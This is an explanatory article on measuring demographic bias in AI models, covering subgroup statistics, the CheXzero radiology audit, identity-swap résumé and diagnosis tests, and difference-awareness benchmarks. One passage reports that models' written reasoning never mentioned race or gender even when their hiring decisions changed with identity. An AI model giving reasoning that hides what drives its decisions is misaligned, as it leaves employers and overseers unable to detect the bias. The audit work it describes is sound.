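Intersectional groups quickly get smaller as attributes are added. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. It includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race, nearly half have fewer than 25 people. Testers usually leave out such groups or merge them, so they can't tell whether the model fails them.

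Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small group's own result and ignoring it. The simplest version moves each group's rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = V / (V + S)

A group's estimated rate is w times its measured rate plus (1 − w) times the overall rate, where w = V / (V + S). V is the variance of the true rates between groups, and S is the variance that chance adds to this group's measured rate. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill people overall, and the groups' true rates typically differ from that by 5 percentage points, so V is 0.05², or 0.0025. In one group, the model misses five of ten ill people. S is then 0.2 × 0.8 / 10, or 0.016, so w is 0.14 and the estimate is 24% instead of 50%. If the model had missed 500 of 1,000, w would be 0.94 and the estimate 48%.

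Herlihy and colleagues use a more refined method, a regression that predicts the result for, say, elderly Hispanic women partly from the results for elderly people, Hispanic people and women. It also allows for an effect specific to the combination if the data support one. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, this method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group's result separately, especially for small groups. But pooling groups this way can hide a real failure on a small group, because it moves that group's result towards the results of people for whom the model works better. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

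Testing more groups also makes it more likely that a tester will find a gap produced by chance. If a model is equally accurate for everyone and a tester runs 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Comparing the best group with the worst is even more likely to mislead. With 25 ill people in each of 32 groups and a true miss rate of 20% in all of them, the highest and lowest observed miss rates would typically differ by about 30 percentage points by chance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that chance inflates many common summaries of group gaps in this way, and proposes a corrected one. On a real dataset, differences that had looked significant no longer were after the correction.

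The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues made 12 comparisons between models trained on a single age group and models trained on a mixture, so they required 99.58% intervals instead of 95%. Four of the 12 differences met this standard. The correction also increases the number of cases needed. With 12 comparisons, detecting a difference between 10% and 15% takes about 1,200 cases per group instead of 690. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value at the full Bonferroni threshold, loosens the threshold a little for each one after that, and stops at the first failure.

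No correction works if the tester looks at the results first and then picks the groups to test. Sutariya and Petersen therefore use a fixed rule to compare each group with its opposite, which also keeps the number of tests down. But their rule compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This leaves out younger men and older women, so a gap could be due to age, sex or both.

A model may do worst on a group that isn't defined by demographics. Bissoto and colleagues used software to sort their X-rays into 15 clusters of similar images. The share of cases the model found ranged from 10% to 98% across these clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics. The clusters often reflected how staff took the X-ray, such as whether the beam passed through the patient from the front or the back.

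### What could not be tested

Audit results should state where evidence is lacking. Roy and colleagues observe that when an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the tester may have looked in the wrong place, or the group may have been too small, and the printed output is the same in each case. In their simulated records, the number of significant results for an attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap relative to the smallest detectable one. Groups in real data can also be too small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* compares two kinds of clinical model within each patient group, but only 57 of 156 groups were large enough for the test.

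Records often lack the demographic information needed to compare accuracy across groups. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2026) lists large public datasets of medical images. Of the ten largest, six record no demographic information and only one records race. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with any information on race or ethnicity. A tester should at least name the untested groups and give the number of cases in each.

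### The CheXzero study

Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on five datasets, in one of the most detailed applications of this procedure to a foundation model. CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports, without separate labels for disease. To diagnose pneumonia, it compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and computes a score from how closely the image matches each one.

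| Dataset | Origin | Images | Patients | Race recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 61,927 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 223,458 | 64,925 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 67,590 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | 5,323 | No |

The model was compared with the three radiologists, whose results were averaged, on the 666-image CheXpert test set. The comparison measured gaps in missed illness between women and men, people over 80 and people aged 18 to 40, white and Black patients, and white men and Black women. The reported gaps were significantly larger for the model than for the radiologists on all three main conditions: fluid around the lungs, lung opacity and an enlarged central chest. For an enlarged central chest, the p-values ranged from about 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻²⁰⁶. The model also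 had larger gaps than the radiologists on the Vietnamese images, for which only sex and age were available.

In MIMIC, the Boston collection, the model missed more illness among women, Black patients and younger adults. Groups with more missed illness also tended to have fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the model gave those groups lower illness scores overall, so that a shared threshold flagged fewer of their patients. The model showed similar disparities on the NIH, CheXpert and VinDr images, and so did a second foundation model, KAD, when Yang and colleagues tested it on MIMIC.

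The researchers examined 48 findings in PadChest that each appeared in more than 100 images and were detected reasonably well by the model. Miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of the 48 findings. Miss rates for patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40 differed by more than 20 points on 45 of the 48.

The researchers also checked whether the model's internal features reveal a patient's sex, age and race. They took 480 MIMIC images, balanced by all three, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers that CheXzero computes just before its output. The classifier's AUC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. Three radiologists looking at the same images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favored the classifier, because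 it had learned from labeled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task.

Yang and colleagues suggest that these features might drive the gaps in diagnosis. Later evidence is mixed. When Askari and Golnari removed most of the demographic information that a simple classifier could read from another model, BiomedCLIP, the excess rate of missed illness among patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points. But a model can contain information about race without using it to diagnose, and in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, the layers of Rad-DINO that revealed the least about race produced some of the largest gaps.

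### How much of the CheXzero result holds up?

The comparison with radiologists is the weakest part. Its 666 images come from only about 500 patients, and *VisualCheXbert* reports that 104 examinations in that test set show fluid around the lungs. If Black patients account for about 5% of these examinations, as they do of images in the rest of CheXpert, only five or six are from Black patients, including two or three from Black women. One more missed case would raise the miss rate for Black patients by nearly 20 percentage points. If the model missed one of five cases, the Wilson interval for the miss rate would run from 4% to 62%.

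The race categories add to the doubt. Yang and colleagues excluded images with no recorded race, but they list 28% of CheXpert images under "other". *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* lists almost exactly the same share of patients as having unknown race, so some Black patients are probably in the wrong category.

The tiny p-values do not establish that the model's gaps between groups differ from the radiologists'. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be higher than those in another. But on a given test set, the model has only one gap between, say, women and men, and so do the radiologists on average. To get two lists, the researchers apparently used the 1,000 bootstrap samples they had drawn to calculate their intervals. An analyst can draw any number of these samples, and drawing more makes the p-value smaller without adding any patients.

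Suppose the model's gap is larger than the radiologists' by one standard error, a difference that chance would produce about 16% of the time. If an analyst draws 100 independent bootstrap samples of each gap and compares them with a rank-sum test, the p-value will be around 10⁻¹⁷. With 1,000 samples of each, it will be around 10⁻¹⁵³. If the published p-values were calculated this way, they correspond to ordinary p-values of about 0.10 to 0.24, which are not significant. The correct values could be lower, because the model and the radiologists read the same images and some of the chance variation cancels out. But the published values give almost no information about what would happen with new patients.

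The largest gaps in PadChest also come from few cases. The biggest difference between the sexes, 24.1 points, is for multiple nodules, which appear in 102 images. The paper gives an interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, a margin of under 2 points, but with 51 cases of each sex the margin should be somewhere between 12 and 19. The biggest difference between age groups, 100 points, is for tracheostomy tubes, which appear in 163 images. If these patients' ages matched the dataset as a whole, perhaps 14 of the images would come from patients aged 18 to 40. Missing a tracheostomy tube on an X-ray also wouldn't leave anyone untreated, because it is a breathing tube already in the patient's neck.

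The MIMIC result is much harder to dismiss. The difference of around 20 points between the youngest and oldest women is based on more than 25,000 images from each group. Even if only 5,000 of a group's images showed illness, the margin of error for its miss rate would be at most 1.4 points, and allowing for repeated images of the same patients would still leave it far below 20. However, the group sizes match the whole of MIMIC, so the test apparently included images on which CheXzero had trained. Software had also extracted the labels from reports. But the model showed similar disparities on datasets it had not trained on, including some that radiologists had labeled. It is therefore well established that CheXzero misses more illness in some groups than in others, but not that its disparities are larger than those of radiologists.

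A better comparison would need many more expert labels. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), an earlier test of a different model, used a much larger part of CheXpert, with 897 scans of Black patients who had fluid around the lungs. That gives a margin of error of about 3 points or less, before allowing for repeated scans of the same patient, but the labels came from software. For now, testers often have to choose between a few cases with good labels and many with doubtful ones.

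### Do other medical foundation models have smaller gaps?

Foundation models learn from far more data than older medical models, which developers trained on labeled examples of specific diseases. The extra data sometimes helps groups that are rare in any single dataset. *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI*, a HealthITAnalytics article, describes a study of cancer tissue in which standard models were less accurate for Black patients than for white ones. The gaps were 3% for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16% for a mutation in brain tumours. Foundation models reduced the gaps, but substantial ones remained.

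The clearest reduction in differences between groups is in text records. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* compares language models prompted with only instructions or a few examples with models trained specifically for the task. The share of stigmatising passages that the trained models found differed on average by 3.7 percentage points between the sexes, 4.6 between races and 7.7 between age groups. For the prompted models, no average difference exceeded 1.6 points.

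On X-rays the advantage is less clear. Khosravi and colleagues used 243,331 images from MIMIC to measure how much more often models wrongly gave a clean result to Black patients than to white patients. The difference was 7.1 percentage points for a conventional model, 8.5 for one built on Rad-DINO and 6.6 for one built on Google's CXR Foundation. The interval for the conventional model, 5.5 to 8.8 points, includes both of the others. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on MIMIC images, which come from Boston, that neither had seen in training. CheXzero generally had larger gaps on images from other hospitals, so testing only on MIMIC would have led to the wrong choice of model for Stanford or Hanoi.

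Results on eye scans are similar. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* found that the gaps in accuracy between age groups and between the sexes were about the same for every foundation model it tested.

In several of these tests, the largest gaps are between age groups. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* tests three foundation models on chest CT scans. The models missed 63% to 80% of illness in patients aged 18 to 40 and 31% to 41% in patients aged 75 to 90. The age gaps were larger than those for race and gender on all eight tasks. On CheXpert, Askari and Golnari found that the miss rate was higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points for models built on BiomedCLIP and 13.6 for those built on Rad-DINO. The differences between Black and white patients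 were 9.5 and 10.6 points respectively, and those between the sexes were close to zero. Illness is usually rarer in younger patients, which can raise even a well-calibrated model's miss rate for them.

The pattern does not reliably hold from one hospital to another. When Askari and Golnari repeated their test on the NIH images, they found only small gaps, except that patients aged 60 to 80 had fewer missed cases. They decided not to combine the two sets of results. Models with similar overall performance can also differ across groups. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models that detected diabetic eye disease about equally well overall. The model trained on a younger population had an AUC 0.073 higher than the other model's for patients under 40, but 0.047 lower for those over 70.

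The size of the gap between groups can be a misleading way to choose between models. *FairLLaVA* (2026) includes several models that write X-ray reports, such as Google's MedGemma, that have small gaps but write much worse reports than the best models. Similarly, in *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), DINOv2 was the only model with no significant gap in any group, but it also had the lowest typical score. The X-ray model RayDINO, by contrast, is more accurate overall than older models but seems to have a larger gap between the sexes, according to *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*. A hospital that picked the model with the smallest gap could end up with one that misses more illness in every group, so it needs to see each group's error rate as well as the gap.

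## What can be learned by changing only a person's stated identity?

An identity-swap test gives a model the same case several times and changes only the stated or signalled identity of the person in it. For example, two résumés might list the same jobs, degree and skills, one under the name Emily Walker and the other under Ryan Allen. If the model's answers to the two résumés differ more than its answers to two identical copies would, it is reacting to the identity. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, which makes the method useful in hiring.

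The method comes from field experiments on employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under names common among white Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) recounts that the white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped white applicants much more than Black ones. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The 2004 gap was about 3 percentage points, so the two results are closer than the 50% figure suggests.

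An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under twelve names. A language model that receives each request separately has no memory of the others, so it can judge every version of every résumé.

### How to run the test

The tester writes a version of each case for every identity, then uses software to check that only the identity differs. Each group needs many names. If Emily Walker is the only name used for white women, a reaction to that name could be mistaken for a reaction to white women. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender.

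For each case, the tester subtracts the result for one version from the result for the other, then averages these differences. With n cases, the 95% interval for the average is:

d ± 1.96 × s / √n

Here d is the average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary. Comparing versions of the same case removes the variation between cases, which is often much larger than the effect of identity. In one of Keita and colleagues' comparisons, a model's salary estimates were $899 higher on average for the male versions of 2,484 résumés, and s was about $3,000, so the margin of error is about $120. If the tester had instead compared 2,484 men with 2,484 different women, and the standard deviation of salary estimates across résumés had been $25,000, the margin would have been about $1,390, and a gap of $899 could easily be due to chance.

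For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs in which the two versions get different answers matter. If a model invites only the woman in 40 of 1,000 pairs and only the man in 20, the gap in invitation rates is 2 percentage points. The test statistic is (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20), or 2.6, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.96 for statistical significance.

The sample size is the number of cases, not the number of requests, because a model's answers about the same case tend to be similar. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests, but their sample size is 2,484, the number of résumés those requests cover.

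Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester should also send some identical requests twice to see how much the answers differ by chance. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to suggest jobs for each candidate. The average overlap between the top-five lists for male and female versions, measured as the number of titles on both lists divided by the number on either, was only 0.37. But in a smaller test on eight résumés, changing the gender made no detectable difference. Answers for a man and a woman had an overlap of 0.53, and two answers to the same request had an overlap of 0.52.

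The wording of the request also affects the results. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates varied across 820 ways of asking for a hiring decision. A tester who uses only one wording may be measuring a quirk of that wording.

### Salaries for the same résumé

Keita and colleagues used résumés from a public collection that covers 24 occupations. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for a woman and one for a man in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. They gave every version to five models twice, once with the model in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. Each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

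The paper appeared in November 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and open-mistral-7b) all first came out in 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5-turbo is no longer available, and current models may behave differently.

When the researchers told the models to consider the whole profile, every model gave men a higher average salary estimate in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It was not reliably smaller for the senior role. Across five models and three versions of the salary question, the gap was significantly smaller for that role in seven of 15 comparisons and larger in two.

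The versions differed in more than names and pronouns. The researchers described women with words such as "empathetic" and "supportive", and men with words such as "decisive" and "analytical", because people often describe women and men that way. Some descriptions also suggested different jobs. A man might be a "board committee chair" and a woman a "team lead", and an employer could reasonably pay a committee chair more, whatever their gender. When both versions said "business leader", the gap still favored men in all ten combinations of model and role, but it was statistically significant in only six.

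To separate these influences, the researchers took 300 résumés and paired each identity with each kind of description. For instance, a man could be "empathetic" and a woman "decisive". They could then measure the effect of a male name, honorific and pronouns when the description stays the same, and the effect of a male-style description when the identity stays the same. These two effects add up to the whole gap. GPT-3.5-turbo had been retired, so the experiment covers four models.

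| Model and role | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-style description | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −0.19%* | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior | +0.45%* | +1.51% | +1.96% |
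| Llama, senior | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior | +0.47%* | +2.85% | +3.32% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The description raised the estimate in every row, while the male identity clearly raised it in four of the eight. The headline gap of 0.98% to 2.82% is therefore too high as a measure of how much gender alone changes the models' estimates. There is no sign that a male identity raised GPT-4o-mini's estimates. The descriptions could still disadvantage women if referees and applicants describe women as supportive more often than they describe men that way. Removing names from résumés would then leave that part of the gap in place.

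Gaps in the other outputs were small or hard to interpret. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions. Recommendations used more words for warmth about women and more words for assertiveness about men, but they largely repeated words that the researchers had put in the résumés.

The race comparisons are also difficult to interpret. Each version listed memberships, such as the National Society of Black Engineers, that an employer might count as experience. When the researchers asked four models to identify the groups from the full profile, they recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American versions only 48% of the time and white versions 8%. Otherwise, the models mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing Black candidates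 with candidates of unknown race.

### Why do hiring studies disagree?

Other swap tests have found an advantage for women and for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants whose names signalled their race and gender. Every request included one of four instructions against bias. In a simple version of the test, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero.

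The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are averages over the four instructions. The largest average in the study was about 12 points, but the gap reached 15 points for one combination of model, context and instruction. Wherever the added context produced a gap, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

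Meta's page includes language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the identity changed, so an employer who read it would have found no sign of bias.

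*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when nine models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates. The models generally chose white men least often, although GPT-5 chose each group at nearly the same rate. For a sales job that required German, the gaps were smaller or reversed.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advertisement instead. They told six small open models the candidate's gender or race and asked how strongly they would recommend the job to that person. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered the ratings for women, while words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings for candidates who weren't white. In the main gender experiment, however, the job titles changed along with the wording, from titles like Senior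 Sales Strategist to Patient Care Coordinator, so some of the effect may come from the type of job.

These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions and told the models not to discriminate. Keita and colleagues measured salary estimates and gave no such instruction, though they described the recruiter as valuing fairness. A model might estimate a lower salary for a woman because women earn less on average, yet favor her for an interview to avoid discrimination. That would explain both findings, but neither study tested it.

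Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers have overcorrected in training their models not to discriminate against minorities. The direction of the interview results fits this explanation, but GPT-5's nearly equal choices suggest that developers can avoid overcorrecting. The obvious next step is to give the same current models the same résumés, ask for both interview decisions and salaries, and include the instruction against bias in only half of the requests.

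The format of the test can also change the size of a gap. Suppose a model scores every woman one point higher out of 100 than an otherwise identical man. If it has to choose between the two, it will pick the woman every time. If it judges each applicant separately and accepts everyone who scores at least 70, the extra point changes the result only for people right at the cut-off.

A model can also pass a swap test while being bad at choosing people, because a model that chose at random would treat every identity equally. Castleman and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could pick the better of two candidates. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% to 59%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were refusals to choose.

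### Qualifications and proxies

A swap test holds qualifications constant, but groups of real applicants may differ in education, experience and where they live. If women get lower scores on average, an employer needs to know why. Under US law, the employer may be able to justify a gap that comes from job-related qualifications, but would have a much harder time if it comes from applicants' names.

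Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate these causes. They used US survey data to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that characteristics such as gender, race, education and experience occur together about as often as they do in the population. Models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers divide the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts:

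Total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and home state. To estimate the effect of gender through qualifications, the researchers calculate how scores would change if women had the education and experience they would have had as men, while their names and home states stayed the same. They repeat the calculation with male names and home states, then average the two results.

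Direct and indirect effects can cancel out. If being male adds 2 points directly, subtracts 3 through qualifications and adds 1 through proxies, men and women will have equal average scores, and an audit of those averages would miss all three effects. Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, and found six in which direct and indirect effects largely cancelled out. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 combinations. Adding a photograph to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons.

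The estimates of direct effects are less convincing. The researchers report direct effects in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé stated neither gender nor race. But a model can infer an applicant's gender only from what the résumé contains, such as the name, and the researchers count the effect of a name as a proxy effect. They also merged rare categories before estimating the effects, so the direct estimates may include some of the effect of individual names. The models may well be reacting to an identity they have inferred, but the division between direct and proxy effects looks unreliable.

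The choice of what counts as a qualification also affects the answer. A woman may have fewer years of experience because she took time off to care for a child, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that should lower her score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that others might classify the attributes differently.

They also object that swapping names breaks the natural links between a person's characteristics. This matters for predicting the gap in a real pool of applicants, because some of the invented people would rarely apply. It matters less for testing whether a model reacts to identity, where a swap test is simpler and needs fewer assumptions.

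### A medical test with 288 comparisons

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 286 published radiology cases. The researchers gave each patient eight identities, combining two sexes with four racial or ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version, using a written description of the scan in some runs and the images in others. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and repeated each request three times, which produced 123,552 answers.

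Accuracy hardly varied with identity. From written descriptions, GPT-5 was right 80.5% to 82.3% of the time across all eight identities and three prompts. From images, it was right 48.3% to 51.4% of the time.

The researchers made 216 comparisons between racial groups and found ten significant differences. They also made 72 comparisons between the sexes and found four. They conclude that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases in diagnostic radiology". But they tested each comparison at the 5% level and did not correct for the number of tests. If identity made no difference at all, the expected number of significant results would be:

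- Race: 216 × 0.05 = 10.8
- Sex: 72 × 0.05 = 3.6

The ten and four they found are almost exactly what chance would produce. The p-values also show no sign of a real effect. In 288 tests, chance would produce about three below 0.01, but there were none. With a Bonferroni correction, a race difference would need a p-value below about 0.0002 to be significant, and the smallest was about 0.02.

Three of the 14 significant results also depend on the same number. With the basic prompt, Gemini correctly diagnosed 28.9% of cases from images when the patient was described as a Hispanic woman, slightly more than for the other identities. The three results compare that figure with the figures for white women, Black women and Hispanic men.

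The researchers also suggest that asking a model to think step by step may reduce bias. That prompt produced no significant differences, compared with ten for the basic prompt and four for a prompt that told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times. Chance alone would produce about five per prompt on average, but the number can vary widely because the comparisons overlap. To show that a prompt reduces bias, the researchers would need to test whether the differences are smaller than under another prompt, rather than count how many are significant.

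Horiuchi and colleagues call their study exploratory and acknowledge that the lack of correction might have led them to overestimate bias. Their evidence doesn't support the claim of bias, but it doesn't show that the models are unbiased either, because the confidence intervals rule out only accuracy gaps larger than about seven percentage points. Many of these published cases were probably in the models' training data. If a model has memorized the answer to a case, changing the patient's race is unlikely to change its diagnosis.

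A model can also be equally accurate across groups and still change its answers based on identity. It could misdiagnose ten patients only when they are described as Black and ten others only when they are described as white. Its accuracy would be the same for both groups, even though race had changed 20 diagnoses. The tester should therefore count how often the answer changes when only the stated identity changes, and compare that with how often it changes when the same request is repeated.

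### What a swap cannot show

As Keita and colleagues note, a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that marks down a name may be reacting to any of these. Other cues have the same problem. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The open models they tested favored the candidates from the historically Black colleges, but colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach.

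Karvonen and Marks found some evidence that race was at least part of the reason. Using a separate set of texts that signalled race, they calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity for Black and white people. This difference gives a direction, u. They then adjusted the model's activity, v, whenever it read a résumé:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activity lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment puts every applicant at that midpoint. It greatly reduced the gap between the colleges, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. If the models had been reacting only to prestige, the adjustment should have had little effect.

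A more basic limit is that a swap changes the label on a person's data but not the data. When Horiuchi and colleagues described a patient as a Black woman, the scan still came from the original patient, so their test could not have found the kind of gap that Yang and colleagues found in CheXzero, which missed more illness in X-rays of Black women. Changing a speaker's name won't reveal that a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with that speaker's dialect. Finding such gaps requires recordings, images or records from real members of each group.

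A swap test also assumes that identity shouldn't affect the answer, but sometimes it should. Horiuchi and colleagues left out 44 cases involving diseases that are much more common in one sex, because a doctor would rightly take the patient's sex into account.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. For example, US law has historically made men, but not women, subject to the draft. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear at work can forbid a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. A model that gave the same answer for both groups would be wrong in each case. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for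 ignoring group differences.

They therefore wrote a benchmark of 16,000 questions. Half of the questions call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. Each offers two groups and a third option that treats them the same. The researchers calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness: of the questions that call for different treatment, the share on which the model picks the right group.
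- Contextual awareness: the number of those correct picks, divided by that number plus the number of times the model picks a group when it should treat both equally.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind. It picks the right group on 600 of the first kind and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the second. Its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 75%. A model that always treated both groups the same would have a difference awareness of zero. Wang and colleagues also found that asking a model to remove bias from its answer can make it worse at recognising legitimate differences.

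Half of the benchmark tests facts, such as the law, and the other half depends on values. One set of questions asks whether there should be an effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and the benchmark counts "yes" as correct if the group is underrepresented. Many people would disagree with that scoring, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose only the parts whose values they accept.

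Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often can recognise these differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, on the questions that depend on values. Their method first asks the model whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then asks for a decision. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, compared with four other ways of prompting. However, a model can raise that score by treating groups differently more often, so the score needs to be read alongside contextual awareness. When the researchers corrected a model's answer to the first question, the final decision sometimes failed to improve or got worse, which suggests that the first step wasn't always the obstacle.

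A tester can allow for legitimate differences by deciding beforehand which answers should change with identity. For example, a medical chatbot should mention possible pregnancy to a woman who reports nausea but not to a man, and it should treat chest pain as equally serious in both.

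## How does bias get into a foundation model?

To make a foundation model, developers gather data, train the model to reduce its errors, and often compress it, train it further on people's preferences and add filters before release. Any of these stages can make the model worse for some groups, and the right remedy depends on which one did. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that practitioners often pick a fairness measure and force a finished model to satisfy it, which tends to have little practical effect and can widen the gap between groups. But finding the cause is hard. When the researchers asked 37 students with training in machine learning to trace a harm to its source, several teams simply blamed "biased data".

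### Four problems in the data

Training data may include too few examples from a group. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, contains only 1.4% Asian patients, according to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a collection of 10,000 patients would include 140 Asian patients, and a mutation carried by 5% of them would appear in seven. Collecting more examples can help. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) cites a Dutch study in which extra training on the speech of under-represented speakers helped a speech recogniser make fewer errors on their speech. Some developers instead generate artificial images of rare patients, but these inherit any bias in the model that generates them.

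Adding more examples doesn't fix bias if the measurements are less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can distort the reading. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared these readings with blood tests. When the device showed 92% to 96%, the blood test found a level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A model trained on the readings would learn to treat some seriously ill Black patients as healthy. More readings from the same device would have the same error, so the remedy is a better device or enough blood tests to correct the readings.

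Labels can carry past human judgements, as when a hospital program treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so ordinary text acts as its label. In 2022, Michael Sun and colleagues examined the notes of more than 18,000 patients at a Chicago medical centre. The odds that a patient's notes contained a negative description, such as "noncompliant", were 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* points out that such language can pass bias from one clinician to another, and a model trained on the notes could pass it on too. When labels carry bias, the developer needs a different label or a fresh judgement of the cases.

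One language or region can also dominate the data. Queiroz and colleagues counted about 74 million images in large medical datasets, and roughly a third come from a single British source, Moorfields Eye Hospital. Kolluri and colleagues' experiments suggest how such imbalances can affect accuracy. They joined Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, to a language model and trained the connecting part on 100 hours of English recordings, 54 hours of Dutch and 4.2 hours of Danish. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, was about 12% for English and Dutch but about 35% for Danish. Danish may also be harder to transcribe, and Whisper itself was probably trained on less of it.

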